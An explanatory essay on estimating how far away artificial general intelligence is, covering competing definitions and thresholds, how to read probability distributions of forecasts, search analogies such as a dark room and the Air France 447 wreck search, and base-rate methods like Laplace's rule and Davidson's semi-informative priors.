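# How far away is artificial general intelligence? Estimating the distance when the path is unknown

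## What is being estimated, and which parts of the path are unknown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from systems that do only one thing, such as play chess, however well they do it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are called timelines. Governments, companies and researchers use them to decide what to regulate, build or study. The forecasts range from "already here" to the next century, partly because people disagree about where the technology is going and partly because they use the same term for different events. No one has a tested theory of what general intelligence requires, so no one can calculate how much work remains.

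### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). They wanted a name for the field's original goal, which included physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots remained clumsy, and the common definition narrowed towards what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

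Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measures mental abilities against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and vision, each worth a tenth of the score. A system could score 100% and still lack the specialist know-how that an employer pays for.

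The same system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held if AGI means task performance, but failed if it means a full psychometric profile, efficient learning of new skills, or the "competent" level on Google DeepMind's scale. There was too little evidence about replaced labour to judge the claim on an economic definition. Because one person did all the scoring and newer models have since been released, the disagreement between definitions matters more than the individual verdicts.

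### Four thresholds, and why the years differ

Forecasters avoid the problem by naming a threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better than people and at lower cost. It told them to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. "Every task" includes wiring a house, so reaching this threshold requires good, cheap robots.

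In a 2023 written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil mainly discussed when AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This question leaves out robots. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's current forecasting group, sets a higher standard of skill. Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a threshold defined by consequences. His "transformative AI" is capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable.

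Two people with identical beliefs about the next thirty years will give different dates if one is asked when AI will be able to do remote jobs and the other when it will be able to do every task. The second date will be later because physical tasks also require better robots. In a comment on the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo described a sequence in which AI can first do nearly all remote tasks, then has the power to overcome humanity, then can do nearly all tasks of any kind, and only later actually takes over those tasks. Kokotajlo guessed that the first three would fall within a single year. Others expect wider gaps. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that is plainly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields, and a one-in-four chance that the gap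 will last more than ten.

Wording can also change the forecast date even when the event is nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also asked some of their respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers could not explain the gap. Different thresholds therefore don't explain every difference between forecasts. People can also disagree about when the same threshold will be reached. On the remote-jobs question, the three people in Habryka's dialogue gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years.

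### A cloud with no edge

Ord defends vague targets by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, to the clear air above it. Hikers planning a route up the mountain find the idea of the cloud useful, because it tells them to rope themselves together for the poor visibility and to bring cameras for the view. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they could not agree on a single step at which they entered the cloud, yet at some point they are plainly in it, and later plainly above it. The idea helps them much less while they are in the haze than it did when they were planning.

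In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, already count as AGI. They compare machines with individual humans, according to Johnson's account for the university. No person knows everything or masters every task, so a machine doesn't have to either. It also doesn't need a body or a human-like design, and its errors don't disqualify it, since people misremember too. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems; and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the leading models had passed the first two. Almost no human would pass a test that required the third.

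Those who want a higher bar differ on what it should be. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet; it would learn better than people do from less reading. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could do alone. Goertzel's complaint is an odd objection to calling an AI *human-level*, since most people could not match a leading researcher either. Bach's point has more force, because a job often consists of learning things that nobody wrote down.

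Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is between people who look at generality and people who look at level of ability. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang each said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and there is no generally accepted test.

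Ord also sets the bar somewhat above current systems. People want their plans to pay off before the world changes dramatically, so they need to forecast when that change will happen. A threshold that the world has already passed without much upheaval is of little use for that.

### The current paradigm

Nearly every forecast includes a judgement about one family of methods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) names pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding as the four drivers of their progress. In March 2025 Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he reported that so far they had.

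In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. At each step the network guesses the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to make the correct word more likely. Good guesses depend on grammar, facts, arithmetic and some model of how people behave, so the network ends up with many abilities that nobody trained into it directly.

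In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Test-time compute means letting the model reason for longer when it is used. The model writes out its working before it answers, trying approaches and dropping them, so the same network gives better answers with more computing power. Agent scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes and review its own results, so it can work on a job for hours instead of replying once.

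The boundaries of the current paradigm are also vague. If someone found a good method for continual learning, in which a system gains lasting knowledge and skills while in use, some people would call it a new paradigm and others a fifth component of the old one. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra raised a similar point about the phrase "compute scaling", which could mean agents built from language models or a brute-force simulation of evolution. Readers learn little from a confident "yes" or "no" on whether the current paradigm leads to AGI unless the author says what the paradigm includes.

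### What an Apollo engineer knew

Researchers can describe every step of this recipe but cannot explain why it works so well. Bergen, who thinks AGI is already here, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), contrasts AI development with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rockets. They knew why their rockets did not explode, what would happen if they made one 25% bigger, and how far away the Moon was. They could use the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel to calculate whether it would get there. Evans argues that AI developers have no equivalent theory, so they can see their systems improving but do not know how far they are from AGI.

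Evans added that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line to where they meet. Researchers can now put both on one scale using an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But they still don't know where on that scale AGI would fall. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used time horizons to forecast what they call the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does.

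One unknown is where the threshold lies, and people who agree about everything measurable can still disagree about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. A crucial difference between them is how much they think a benchmark score reveals about the distance to human-level AI, so a forecaster with Erdil's long timelines could expect the same scores as one with Lifland's shorter timelines.

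Another unknown is how many ideas are missing. Evans writes of "an unknown number of unknown further breakthroughs", and the number may be zero. Even an exact count would not be enough to predict the date, because one idea may take a month to find and another thirty years.

It is also unclear whether the current paradigm can supply whatever is missing. More computing power and better training tasks might close a gap, or closing it might require a different kind of system. A forecast's dates can depend heavily on which is true. In 2023 Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on the growth of computing power captured all or most of what mattered. If they did, Erdil would roughly share Cotra's dates. Otherwise, Erdil saw no clear path and fell back on the long timescales that suit a technology that looks possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

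The last unknown is the speed of research, which depends on money, chips, people and now AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated in November that AI had raised the pace of AI progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Research speed also affects the other unknowns, because if current systems can do good research, they may help find the ideas they lack.

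### How to read a forecast

Errors in estimating the remaining work and the speed of research multiply. If the best guess is six years, half the expected work at twice the expected speed would take one and a half years, while twice the work at half the speed would take twenty-four. So errors by the same factor can move the date four and a half years earlier or eighteen years later. This is why a timeline makes most sense as a probability distribution over years, usually with a peak in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

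Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, answers the remote-jobs question like this:

| Period | Chance that the threshold falls in it | Chance that it has come by the period's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 6% | 10% |
| 2029 | 9% | 19% |
| 2030 | 12% | 31% |
| 2031 | 10% | 41% |
| 2032 | 9% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 26% | 76% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

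The mode is the single most likely year, here 2030. It is a poor summary because the forecaster puts the chance of reaching the threshold by the end of that year at only 31%. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here the end of 2032. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point, at the end of 2028, to the 90% point, at the end of 2060, with a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it. Ord suspects that a policymaker who understood such a forecast would summarize it as having no idea when it will happen. That summary leaves out some of the forecast's information, but Ord thinks it is better than "six years", which most listeners would hear as "five to seven".

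Mixing up these numbers can make an unchanged forecast look as if it has moved. If the invented forecaster mentions 2030 in one interview and 2032 in the next, a reporter might write that AGI has slipped by two years, when 2030 was the mode and 2032 the median of the same forecast. Something similar happened in the winter of 2025–26. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with a new median, or with the date its new model gave when every input was set to its median value. That date can differ from both the mode and the median of the forecast.

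A forecaster's median can also move without any change of mind. Suppose 2030 ends and AI still cannot do those jobs. The 31% that the forecaster had placed on the years up to then is ruled out, and the remaining 69% in the original table has to be rescaled to total 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2032 falls from 50% to 19 out of 69, or about 28%, and the median moves from 2032 to somewhere between 2033 and 2040.

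## The analogy of searching a dark room for a switch

Someone feeling along the walls of an unfamiliar dark room for the light switch may find it with the next movement of the hand or search for another hour. The room gets no brighter as they search, so they know how much wall they have covered but not how much is left. People apply this analogy to AGI because they suspect that some idea is missing and nobody can say where it is. Some conclude that the discovery could come tomorrow, while others think a field still searching in the dark must be far from its goal.

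The analogy has no clear inventor, but Andrew Wiles, the mathematician who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, used a similar one when he compared research to exploring a dark mansion. Singh recounts the story in *Documentary Tidbits*. The explorer stumbles around the first room, bumping into the furniture and slowly learning where each piece stands. After about six months, the explorer finds the switch, sees everything at once, and moves on to the next dark room.

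Wiles's explorer is better off than the person feeling along the wall, because a breakthrough depends on the months of stumbling before it. Wiles could also say roughly how long a room takes because he had lit many of them, whereas nobody has solved AGI or a problem much like it. Even Wiles was once wrong about whether the light was on. He announced his proof after seven years of secret work, then had to repair a flaw in it.

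A problem from psychology is closer in structure to the dark room. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a man who comes home during a blackout with two similar bunches of keys, one for home and one for work. He pulls out one bunch in the dark and tries its keys one by one. As they keep failing, he has to consider both whether the next key will fit and whether he is holding the right bunch. The same arithmetic works for the dark room.

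### A room that surely has a switch

In the simplest version, the searcher knows the size of the room, is sure that it has a switch, thinks every spot is equally likely to hold it and never tries the same spot twice. If the room has 100 spots, the first has a 1 in 100 chance of holding the switch. After 50 failures the next spot has a 1 in 50 chance, and after 99 the last spot is certain to have it. In general, after n failures in a room of N spots, the next spot has a 1/(N − n) chance. This is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet, and here it rises with every failure.

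Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As he and others smash them one by one, the chance that the next bust holds the pearl rises from one in six to certainty.

The hazard rate rises only because the searcher remembers which spots are empty. Someone who forgot and touched the wall at random would have the same chance of finding the switch with each touch, however long they had been searching. A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* thought that AI's victory at the board game Go might have worked like this. If advances arrive at random at a steady average rate, Go looks no closer to being solved until someone solves it. In that case, decades of failure don't change the expected wait for success.

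### A room of unknown size

With AGI, nobody knows how large the room is. Suppose it has 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units of wall, with each size equally likely at the start, and the searcher has covered 80 units without finding the switch. The searcher had a 20% chance of failing for that long in the smallest room, 92% in the middle one and 99.2% in the largest. Dividing each figure by their total gives the posterior probabilities, which take the failed search into account. They are about 9% for the smallest room, 44% for the middle one and 47% for the largest.

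If the searcher is in the smallest room, the next 20 units must contain the switch, because they are all that remains. In the middle room they are 20 of the 920 units left, and in the largest 20 of 9,920. Weighting these chances by the probability of each room gives about a 10.5% chance of finding the switch in the next 20 units. The median wait is about 780 units, and the 80% interval runs from about 19 to about 7,800.

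That interval spans a factor of about 400, even though the searcher's model is fairly definite, with only three possible rooms and a switch guaranteed in each. It is also lopsided, with a one-in-ten chance of finding the switch almost immediately and an even chance of having to search nearly ten times as much wall as anyone has covered so far.

If the next 20 units are also empty, the searcher can rule out the smallest room. The chance of success in the 20 units after that drops to about 1.2%, roughly a ninth of what it was, and the median wait rises to about 860. Each failure leaves less wall to search before reaching the switch, but it can also be evidence that the room is bigger than the searcher hoped.

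The answer also depends heavily on which sizes the searcher was willing to consider in the first place. Here is the same search with a different list of rooms, equally likely as before:

| Possible room sizes | Chance of success in the next 20 units | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 1,000 | 19.6% | about 360 units |
| 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | 10.5% | about 780 units |
| 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 | 7.1% | about 3,960 units |

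Every row uses the same evidence: 80 units searched without finding the switch. Adding one enormous room multiplies the median by five but reduces the chance of early success by only about a third, because that chance comes almost entirely from the smallest room. This is one reason two forecasters can roughly agree about the next few years but disagree widely about the median. Standard formulas such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success from a run of trials, have the same problem because they also start by assuming which chances of success are plausible.

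### A room that may have no switch

Holmes was certain that the pearl was in one of the six busts. A more cautious detective might start with even odds that it was. After five busts had been broken and no pearl found, that detective would give the sixth only a one in seven chance of containing it.

For the general case, call the starting probability that the switch is in the room L. If someone has searched a fraction f of the wall in vain, the probability that the room has a switch at all becomes

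L(1 − f) / (1 − Lf).

With L at 80% and 60% of the wall searched, this is 0.32 divided by 0.52, or about 62%. The chance of finding the switch in the next tenth of the wall has risen from 8% at the start to about 15%. The searcher should therefore be less hopeful that the room has a switch, but more hopeful of finding one in the next stretch of wall.

People find it hard to accept that a failed search can make success less likely overall but more likely at the next step. Falk and colleagues' main example is a letter with an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 33%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. *Hope Function*, a LessWrong post introducing the chapter, applies the same reasoning to AI by treating each year as a drawer, all of them empty so far. The post presents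 this as a reply to a common way of scoffing at old technology forecasts. Someone can become more doubtful that AI will ever arrive and still reasonably give next year a higher chance than they gave last year.

The current paradigm is one room, and the switch may be in another. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a survey in which 76% of respondents rated it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. In the model, that means a low L. A low L doesn't determine how far away AGI is, because the switch could be a short way into the next room.

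Suppose the man with the keys was equally likely to pick up either bunch, and both have the same number of keys. Then every key he hasn't tried is equally likely to open the door, whichever bunch it is on. His failures make it less likely that he has the right bunch, but they give him no reason to switch. He would need other evidence, such as noticing that the keys in his hand are too big for the lock. The same applies to people choosing which approach to AI to work on. A long run of work without AGI lowers the probability that the current paradigm is enough, but a reason to abandon it has to come from evidence about what the paradigm can and can't do.

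Continued investment also doesn't show that the investors are in the right room. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one of them can succeed. In the model, if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until the innovation is found, and there is a positive probability that it never will be. Companies that keep spending on AGI might therefore be acting sensibly and still never find it.

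### When the hand passes over the switch

We have assumed so far that the searcher always notices when they touch the switch, but real searchers can miss what they are looking for. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and after two years of failed searches, a team found the wreckage within a week of starting a new one. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they made the map that guided this search. They scattered 75,000 possible crash sites across the area and gave each the same weight. For each failed search, they multiplied each site's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to total 100%. A site that a search had covered badly therefore kept most of its weight.

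In the month after the crash, ships listened for the aircraft's underwater beacons and heard nothing. According to *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), that search appears to have passed over the crash site. The later team would not have found the aircraft there if it had ruled out the area because of the earlier search.

Suppose the searcher notices the switch only half the time when a hand passes over it. With the same 80% prior and 60% of the wall covered, the chance that the room has a switch falls to about 74% instead of 62%. There is now almost a one-in-three chance that the switch is on wall the searcher has already touched. The AI equivalent is a method that failed because the computers were too small, the data too poor or one detail wrong. Such a method may deserve another try, so a count of failed approaches overstates how much researchers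 have ruled out.

The aircraft had sent its position four minutes before its messages stopped, so investigators could draw a circle of 40 nautical miles around that point and be confident that the wreck was inside. Nobody can draw such a circle for AGI. Even if researchers could, they might still be confident about the wrong part of it. In 2010, search teams found nothing in a rectangle that experts had described as a 95% confidence zone.

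### Not knowing the distance and knowing that it is long

People often slide from saying that nobody knows how far away general AI is to saying that it is far away, which is a different claim. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist told the researcher Vael Gates that general AI was too far in the future for a good estimate, and then put it at "50 plus years". When Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, the neuroscientist didn't know. But "50 plus" is already a strong forecast, because it assigns almost no probability to the next five decades. This is like declaring the next 5,000 units of wall empty without having touched them.

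The neuroscientist did have reasons. Many separate steps remained, and any of them might impose a ceiling. Researchers barely understood why their tools worked, and growth that levels off later can look exponential at first. These are arguments about the room, and if they are right they support a later date, but not knowing the date doesn't make them any stronger.

Researchers probably often concluded that AGI was far away because they couldn't see a route to it. Gates's *Interviews* (2022) covers conversations with 97 AI researchers, mostly people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. About a fifth said that humanity would never develop AGI, and their most common reason was that they couldn't see it happening based on current progress. But in a dark room, nobody can see the switch until they have found it. Failing to see a route is evidence against a short one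 only if a short route would probably be visible by now.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He writes that it will be out of reach "for a long, long time", although nobody knows how long, and that we cannot estimate how hard it is because we don't know what the technology will look like. Two hundred years ago, he points out, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. This uncertainty is a good reason not to give a date, but it doesn't support the claim that the wait will be long. Brooks's better argument is that nobody will fly to the Moon on winged aircraft, however much the aircraft improve. In terms of the dark room, he is claiming that AI researchers are searching the wrong one. That claim needs support from facts about current AI,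 just as the claim about aircraft rests on the lack of air in space.

"It could be tomorrow" has the opposite weakness. It is true in nearly every version of the dark room and gives a planner almost no information. In the example with three rooms, the next unit of wall has about a 0.5% chance of holding the switch, but "could" would be just as true if the chance were 50%.

A searcher who knows nothing cannot avoid taking a side by treating all possibilities equally, because the result depends on what counts as a possibility. If the probability is spread evenly over each of the next 1,000 years, AGI has a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and the median is 500 years. If it is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with a third each for 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, the chance within ten years is 33% and the median is about 32 years. Both look like fair ways to express total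 ignorance. The second is arguably more natural for someone who doesn't even know the scale of the problem, but that is a judgement too, and so is stopping at 1,000 years.

Anyone who gives a narrow range must therefore be relying on something besides ignorance. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sometimes seems to admit that the field doesn't know how to build AGI, yet predicts systems that learn like humans and become superhuman in five to twenty years. The two statements are compatible, because a person can be unsure of the route and still have evidence about how fast the field is moving. But the later end of Sutskever's range is only four times the earlier one, compared with 400 times in the three-room example, so he would need to spell out the evidence that makes his range so much narrower.

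A forecast can also give a reason for favoring later dates and still cover a wide range of them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and 40–45% in the 45 or so years after that, which leaves roughly half the probability for later or never. It gives the later period more probability per year on the view that some ideas are missing, and adds a little to the early period in case that view is mistaken. It also warns that a single probability combines things one has a model of with things one doesn't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years.

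Toby Ord told Wiblin in 2026 that his median for transformative AI was 2038. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months, though he thought that less likely. Ord also stressed that broad uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient date. Governments should hedge against an early arrival and also start on work that may take many years to produce results, such as treaties and new institutions. Someone who hears only that it could come tomorrow, or only that it is far off, would drop the work needed for the other case.

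### What researchers can feel in the dark

AI researchers get more feedback than the person at the wall. They train a system and test it, so they usually know whether the last change helped. They still need to know whether a change that helps now is also a step towards AGI.

Cunningham (2025) imagines innovation as a search for the lowest point in an unknown landscape, and separates three cases. In a random landscape, as in the dark room, knowing the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of any other. In a rugged landscape, neighbouring spots have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated, so a researcher can tell which way is downhill only for the next few steps. A regular landscape has some underlying structure, and a researcher who works it out can use observations from one place to predict heights far away.

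So the value of feedback depends on the landscape. Researchers would see steady improvement in both a regular and a rugged landscape, at least for a while, but it justifies a forecast about distant ground only in the regular one. Cunningham makes the same point about AI's contribution to the search. AI would not help in a random landscape, because people would still have to test one idea at a time, but it could help a great deal if the landscape had underlying structure.

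Feedback can also make people too optimistic. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes Sutskever's 2023 warning that optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He used the self-driving car to remind himself of this.

### Dimmers, more switches and more searchers

A switch is either off or on, but AI may be more like a light on a dimmer. People in the room would first make out the furniture, then read large print, then small print, and they would never agree on when the light came on. The hikers entering a cloud in Forethought's essay have the same problem. A gradual rise would give observers more warning than a switch. It would also make "it could be tomorrow" much less convincing, since a large gap between today's systems and the threshold would take time to close.

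There may also be several switches. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CMSWire that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, although he also saw plenty of room for progress with existing techniques. Suppose that each breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving in any year. If AGI needs one, the chance of having it within two years is 19% and the median wait is seven years. If it needs two, and researchers can begin looking for the second only in the year after they find the first, the figures are 1% and 17 years. If different teams can look for both at the same time, they are about 4% and 12 years. Needing more than one breakthrough therefore reduces the chance of AGI arriving very soon by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance within twenty years.

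The model measures waits in units of wall, so converting them to years requires an assumption about the pace of the search. Suppose the 80 empty units in the three-room example represent the seventy years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research took shape as a field. The table converts the waits into years, first at the average past pace and then assuming that the cumulative amount of searching doubles every five years.

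| Remaining wait | At the average past pace | If total effort doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Early end of the 80% interval (19 units) | 17 years | 1.5 years |
| Median (780 units) | 680 years | 17 years |
| Late end of the 80% interval (7,800 units) | 6,800 years | 33 years |

The rooms and the evidence are the same in both columns. Growing effort makes every date earlier and moves the late dates by far the most. It also weakens the argument that seventy years of failure show how hard the problem is, because half of the searching happened in the last five years of that period.

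These figures illustrate the effect of growth and are not a forecast. Reaching the bottom row would take about a hundred times all the effort so far, and money, chips or electricity might run short long before that. More searchers also may not cover more wall if most of them follow the leading companies and search the same stretch. However, AI systems that do research could speed up the search further.

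### Reaching under an apple tree

In the 2022 LessWrong essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, porby offers a more hopeful picture of blind search. People reach up into an apple tree whose branches they can't see. Unlike the searcher in the dark room, who has found nothing so far, they keep finding fruit, even though they understand the tree no better than the searcher understands the room.

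Frequent success in a blind search is evidence that there is a lot to find. Suppose someone who can't see the branches is picking apples and is equally likely to be under either of two trees. Half of all reaches find an apple in the full tree, but only 5% do in the sparse one. If the person finds four apples in ten reaches, that result is about 200 times more likely under the full tree, so they can be more than 99% sure they are standing under it. A skilled picker might do well even under a sparse tree, but someone who can't see the branches has no such skill, so plentiful apples are the more likely explanation.

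In AI, the apples are the useful abilities that researchers have obtained from fairly simple methods without a theory of why they work. If such methods were rare, researchers should have failed to find them far more often. This is evidence against the idea that researchers can't make much progress until they understand intelligence. But companies announce their successes and seldom publish their failures, so the success rate may look higher to outsiders than it is.

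How much this shortens the distance to AGI depends on where AGI is on the tree. If it is a large pile of the same apples people are already picking, their high rate of success suggests that they will have enough before long. But it may be a single apple near the top, out of reach without a ladder. In that case, plenty of fruit on the low branches would be little help in estimating the wait, and the picking could go well until those branches were bare. In 2022, the neuroscientist Gates interviewed expected something like this, warning that a field that advances without understanding gets badly stuck once it hits a wall. More than four years later, Benjamin Todd reported that all four drivers of AI progress were still working, so the low branches were not bare yet.

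## Calculations from past effort, brain comparisons and lists of required steps

Forecasters can estimate how far away AGI is without knowing much about how it would work. They can count the years researchers have spent trying to build it, compare AI with the brain, or list what has to happen first. The best-known examples date from 2020 to 2023 and are out of date as forecasts, but their arithmetic shows where such estimates come from and which guesses they depend on.

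### Counting years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, can also estimate the chance of success after a run of failures. Tom Davidson (2021) applied it to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

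Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1 / (n + 2). Dividing 1 / (n + 2) by 1 / (n + 1) gives the chance that the next trial fails when n have already failed, which is (n + 1) / (n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1 / (n + 2). For the next k trials taken together, the chance of at least one success is

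k / (n + k + 1).

Counting from 1956, AI research will have gone 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026, unless you think AGI is already here. With n = 70 and k = 10, the formula gives 10/81, or about a 12% chance in the next ten years. The chance for 2027 alone is 1 in 72. The median wait is 71 years, because the median under this rule is always one trial longer than the search so far. The 80% interval runs from about 8 years to about 640.

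The rule's initial estimates are far too high. With n = 0, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have believed that in 1956. Seventy failures lower the estimate, but it still depends on that starting point.

Davidson also objected that the early figures depend on an arbitrary choice of trial. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of success in the first decade is 83% instead of 91%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%. The choice matters less as failures accumulate. After 70 years, one-month trials give 12.5% for the next decade and ten-year trials give 11%. But the excessive optimism at the start doesn't fade in the same way, and correcting it changes the answer a lot.

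### A more believable starting point

Laplace's rule gives the same results as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Davidson's main correction amounts to adding more imaginary failures. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1 in N, the forecaster begins with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures, and the chance of success within the next k trials becomes

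k / (N + n + k − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table shows how much the result depends on N when each trial is a calendar year and the count begins in 1956. The last column adds six more years of failure to Davidson's calculation.

| Chance of AGI in the first year of research | Chance by the end of 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | Chance by the end of 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
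|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson chose N using reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to supply a base rate. He thought the most informative class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he set his conservative estimate lower than it suggests, at a 25% chance of success within 100 years of work. That corresponds to a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. His optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to 1 in 50 in the first year.

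Davidson used other reference classes to set upper limits on the yearly chance of AGI. He assumed that two past developments had transformed work and society as much as people expect AGI to, which put the yearly chance below 1 in 130. He also checked whether his method would predict too many revolutions. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies and each had a high chance of success, new ones should appear very often. Davidson expected fewer than one every twenty years, which implied a first-year chance below 1 in 100.

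The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI, so he gave this class the least weight. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. He called all the arguments for these numbers "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

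If the starting chance is 1 in 300, the failures since 1956 lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 370. Someone who expected the search to take centuries would not be surprised that it has lasted seventy years. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have relied mainly on how hard they thought the problem was before research began, and only slightly on the lack of success so far.

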